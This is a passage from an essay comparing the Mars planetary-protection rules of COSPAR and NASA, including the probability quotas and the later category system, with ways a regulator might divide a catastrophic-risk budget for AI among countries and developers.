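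No Mars mission flew under the 1978 recommendations, but Sterns writes that similar revisions removed the need to decontaminate spacecraft bound for Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. The new values drew on data from Mars and on what was known about the limits of life, but the committee chose the exact numbers by judgment. It said it did so reluctantly, because the rules required a number. A regulator that divides an AI risk budget should expect developers to argue over such inputs at least as hard as over their shares. Lowering one estimate for everybody is also easier politically than moving part of one party's share to another.

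Harrison and North had found a deeper problem in 1973. The method treated each organism's fate as independent, although all of them depended on the same unknown conditions on Mars. Suppose a lander releases 1,000 organisms, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of growing. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one grows is about 9.5%. But if the 1 in 10,000 is the chance that Mars can support such life at all, either all of them grow or none do, and the risk is 0.01% however many there are.

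The same dependence would link the missions of different nations. If Mars cannot support microbes, no country can use any of its share of the risk, but if microbes grow easily there, one careless flight could be enough to contaminate it. Adding the national shares would then overstate the joint risk. Multiplying average values could instead understate the risk, as Harrison and North described, because a crash might both release more organisms than a soft landing and scatter them far from the planned site, perhaps in a wetter region.

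### From quotas to categories

After 1978 NASA looked for a simpler, less mathematical system. It proposed one to COSPAR in 1982, which adopted it in 1984. Under the new rules, requirements depend on where a spacecraft is going and what it will do there. In the version the National Research Council described in 2006, a mission to Venus had no requirements, while a Mars flyby had to limit its chance of hitting the planet. A Mars lander could carry no more organisms than Viking did before heat treatment. If the lander was going to look for life, it or the relevant instruments had to meet the stricter level Viking reached after heat treatment.

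Engineers can check these rules much more easily than a contamination probability, though not perfectly. The standard laboratory count records only organisms that grow under particular conditions, and such methods can miss up to 99% of the microbes in a population. Allowing 300,000 spores also still depends on a judgment that each has a very small chance of growing, but mission planners no longer have to argue about that chance before every launch.

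As Tennen points out, the 1984 guidelines completely gave up the overall probability limit, and with it the national shares. If twice as many landers fly, each can comply while the combined risk doubles. The period of protection, instead of ending for everyone in 1988, now restarts with each launch, and a Mars orbiter has to meet limits on its chance of crashing over the following 50 years. AI companies' capability thresholds involve the same trade-off.

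### What AI regulators could copy

The chain of limits is the most useful part of the case because it meant that COSPAR did not need to know how each spacecraft worked, and the engineers responsible for a rocket stage did not need to negotiate with the Soviet Union. An international body could similarly assign shares of AI risk to countries and let each government divide its share among developers. Countries could use different claims rules, as long as they measured risk in the same way.

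The arithmetic was easier for Mars than it is for AI. Planners expected 60 to 100 missions over about two decades, and an official could refuse approval for each one before its launch date. A single AI company may run thousands of agents, start more within minutes and change the model behind them. Spacecraft also rarely made one another more dangerous, so COSPAR faced nothing comparable to the 30 points of interaction among the three developers in the earlier example.

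The risk was divided among states, few of which could reach another planet. NASA could impose limits on American missions because it ran them. COSPAR's recommendations had no legal force, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits "harmful contamination" without setting a numerical limit. Private AI developers would need a government to bind them. The Ranger programme shows that the pressure of national prestige alone could make sterilisation a lower priority. AI developers also compete for customers, which Mars missions did not, and this would probably add to the pressure.

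The harm was also different. Contaminating Mars would have permanently deprived scientists of the chance to study an uncontaminated planet, but it would not have killed anyone on Earth, including the people who took the risk. An AI catastrophe could harm developers and governments along with everyone else, which gives them a stronger reason to agree on a limit and to insist on inspections. It also makes a mistaken estimate of the risk much harder to accept.

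COSPAR nevertheless chose a very low limit. One in 1,000 over twenty years is about half a point a year, compared with the 30-point budget in the three-developer example. The lower of the two AI forecasts in the previous section was about 8 points a year, so a regulator that believed it would have to cut the risk by about 94% to hold AI to COSPAR's limit for Mars.
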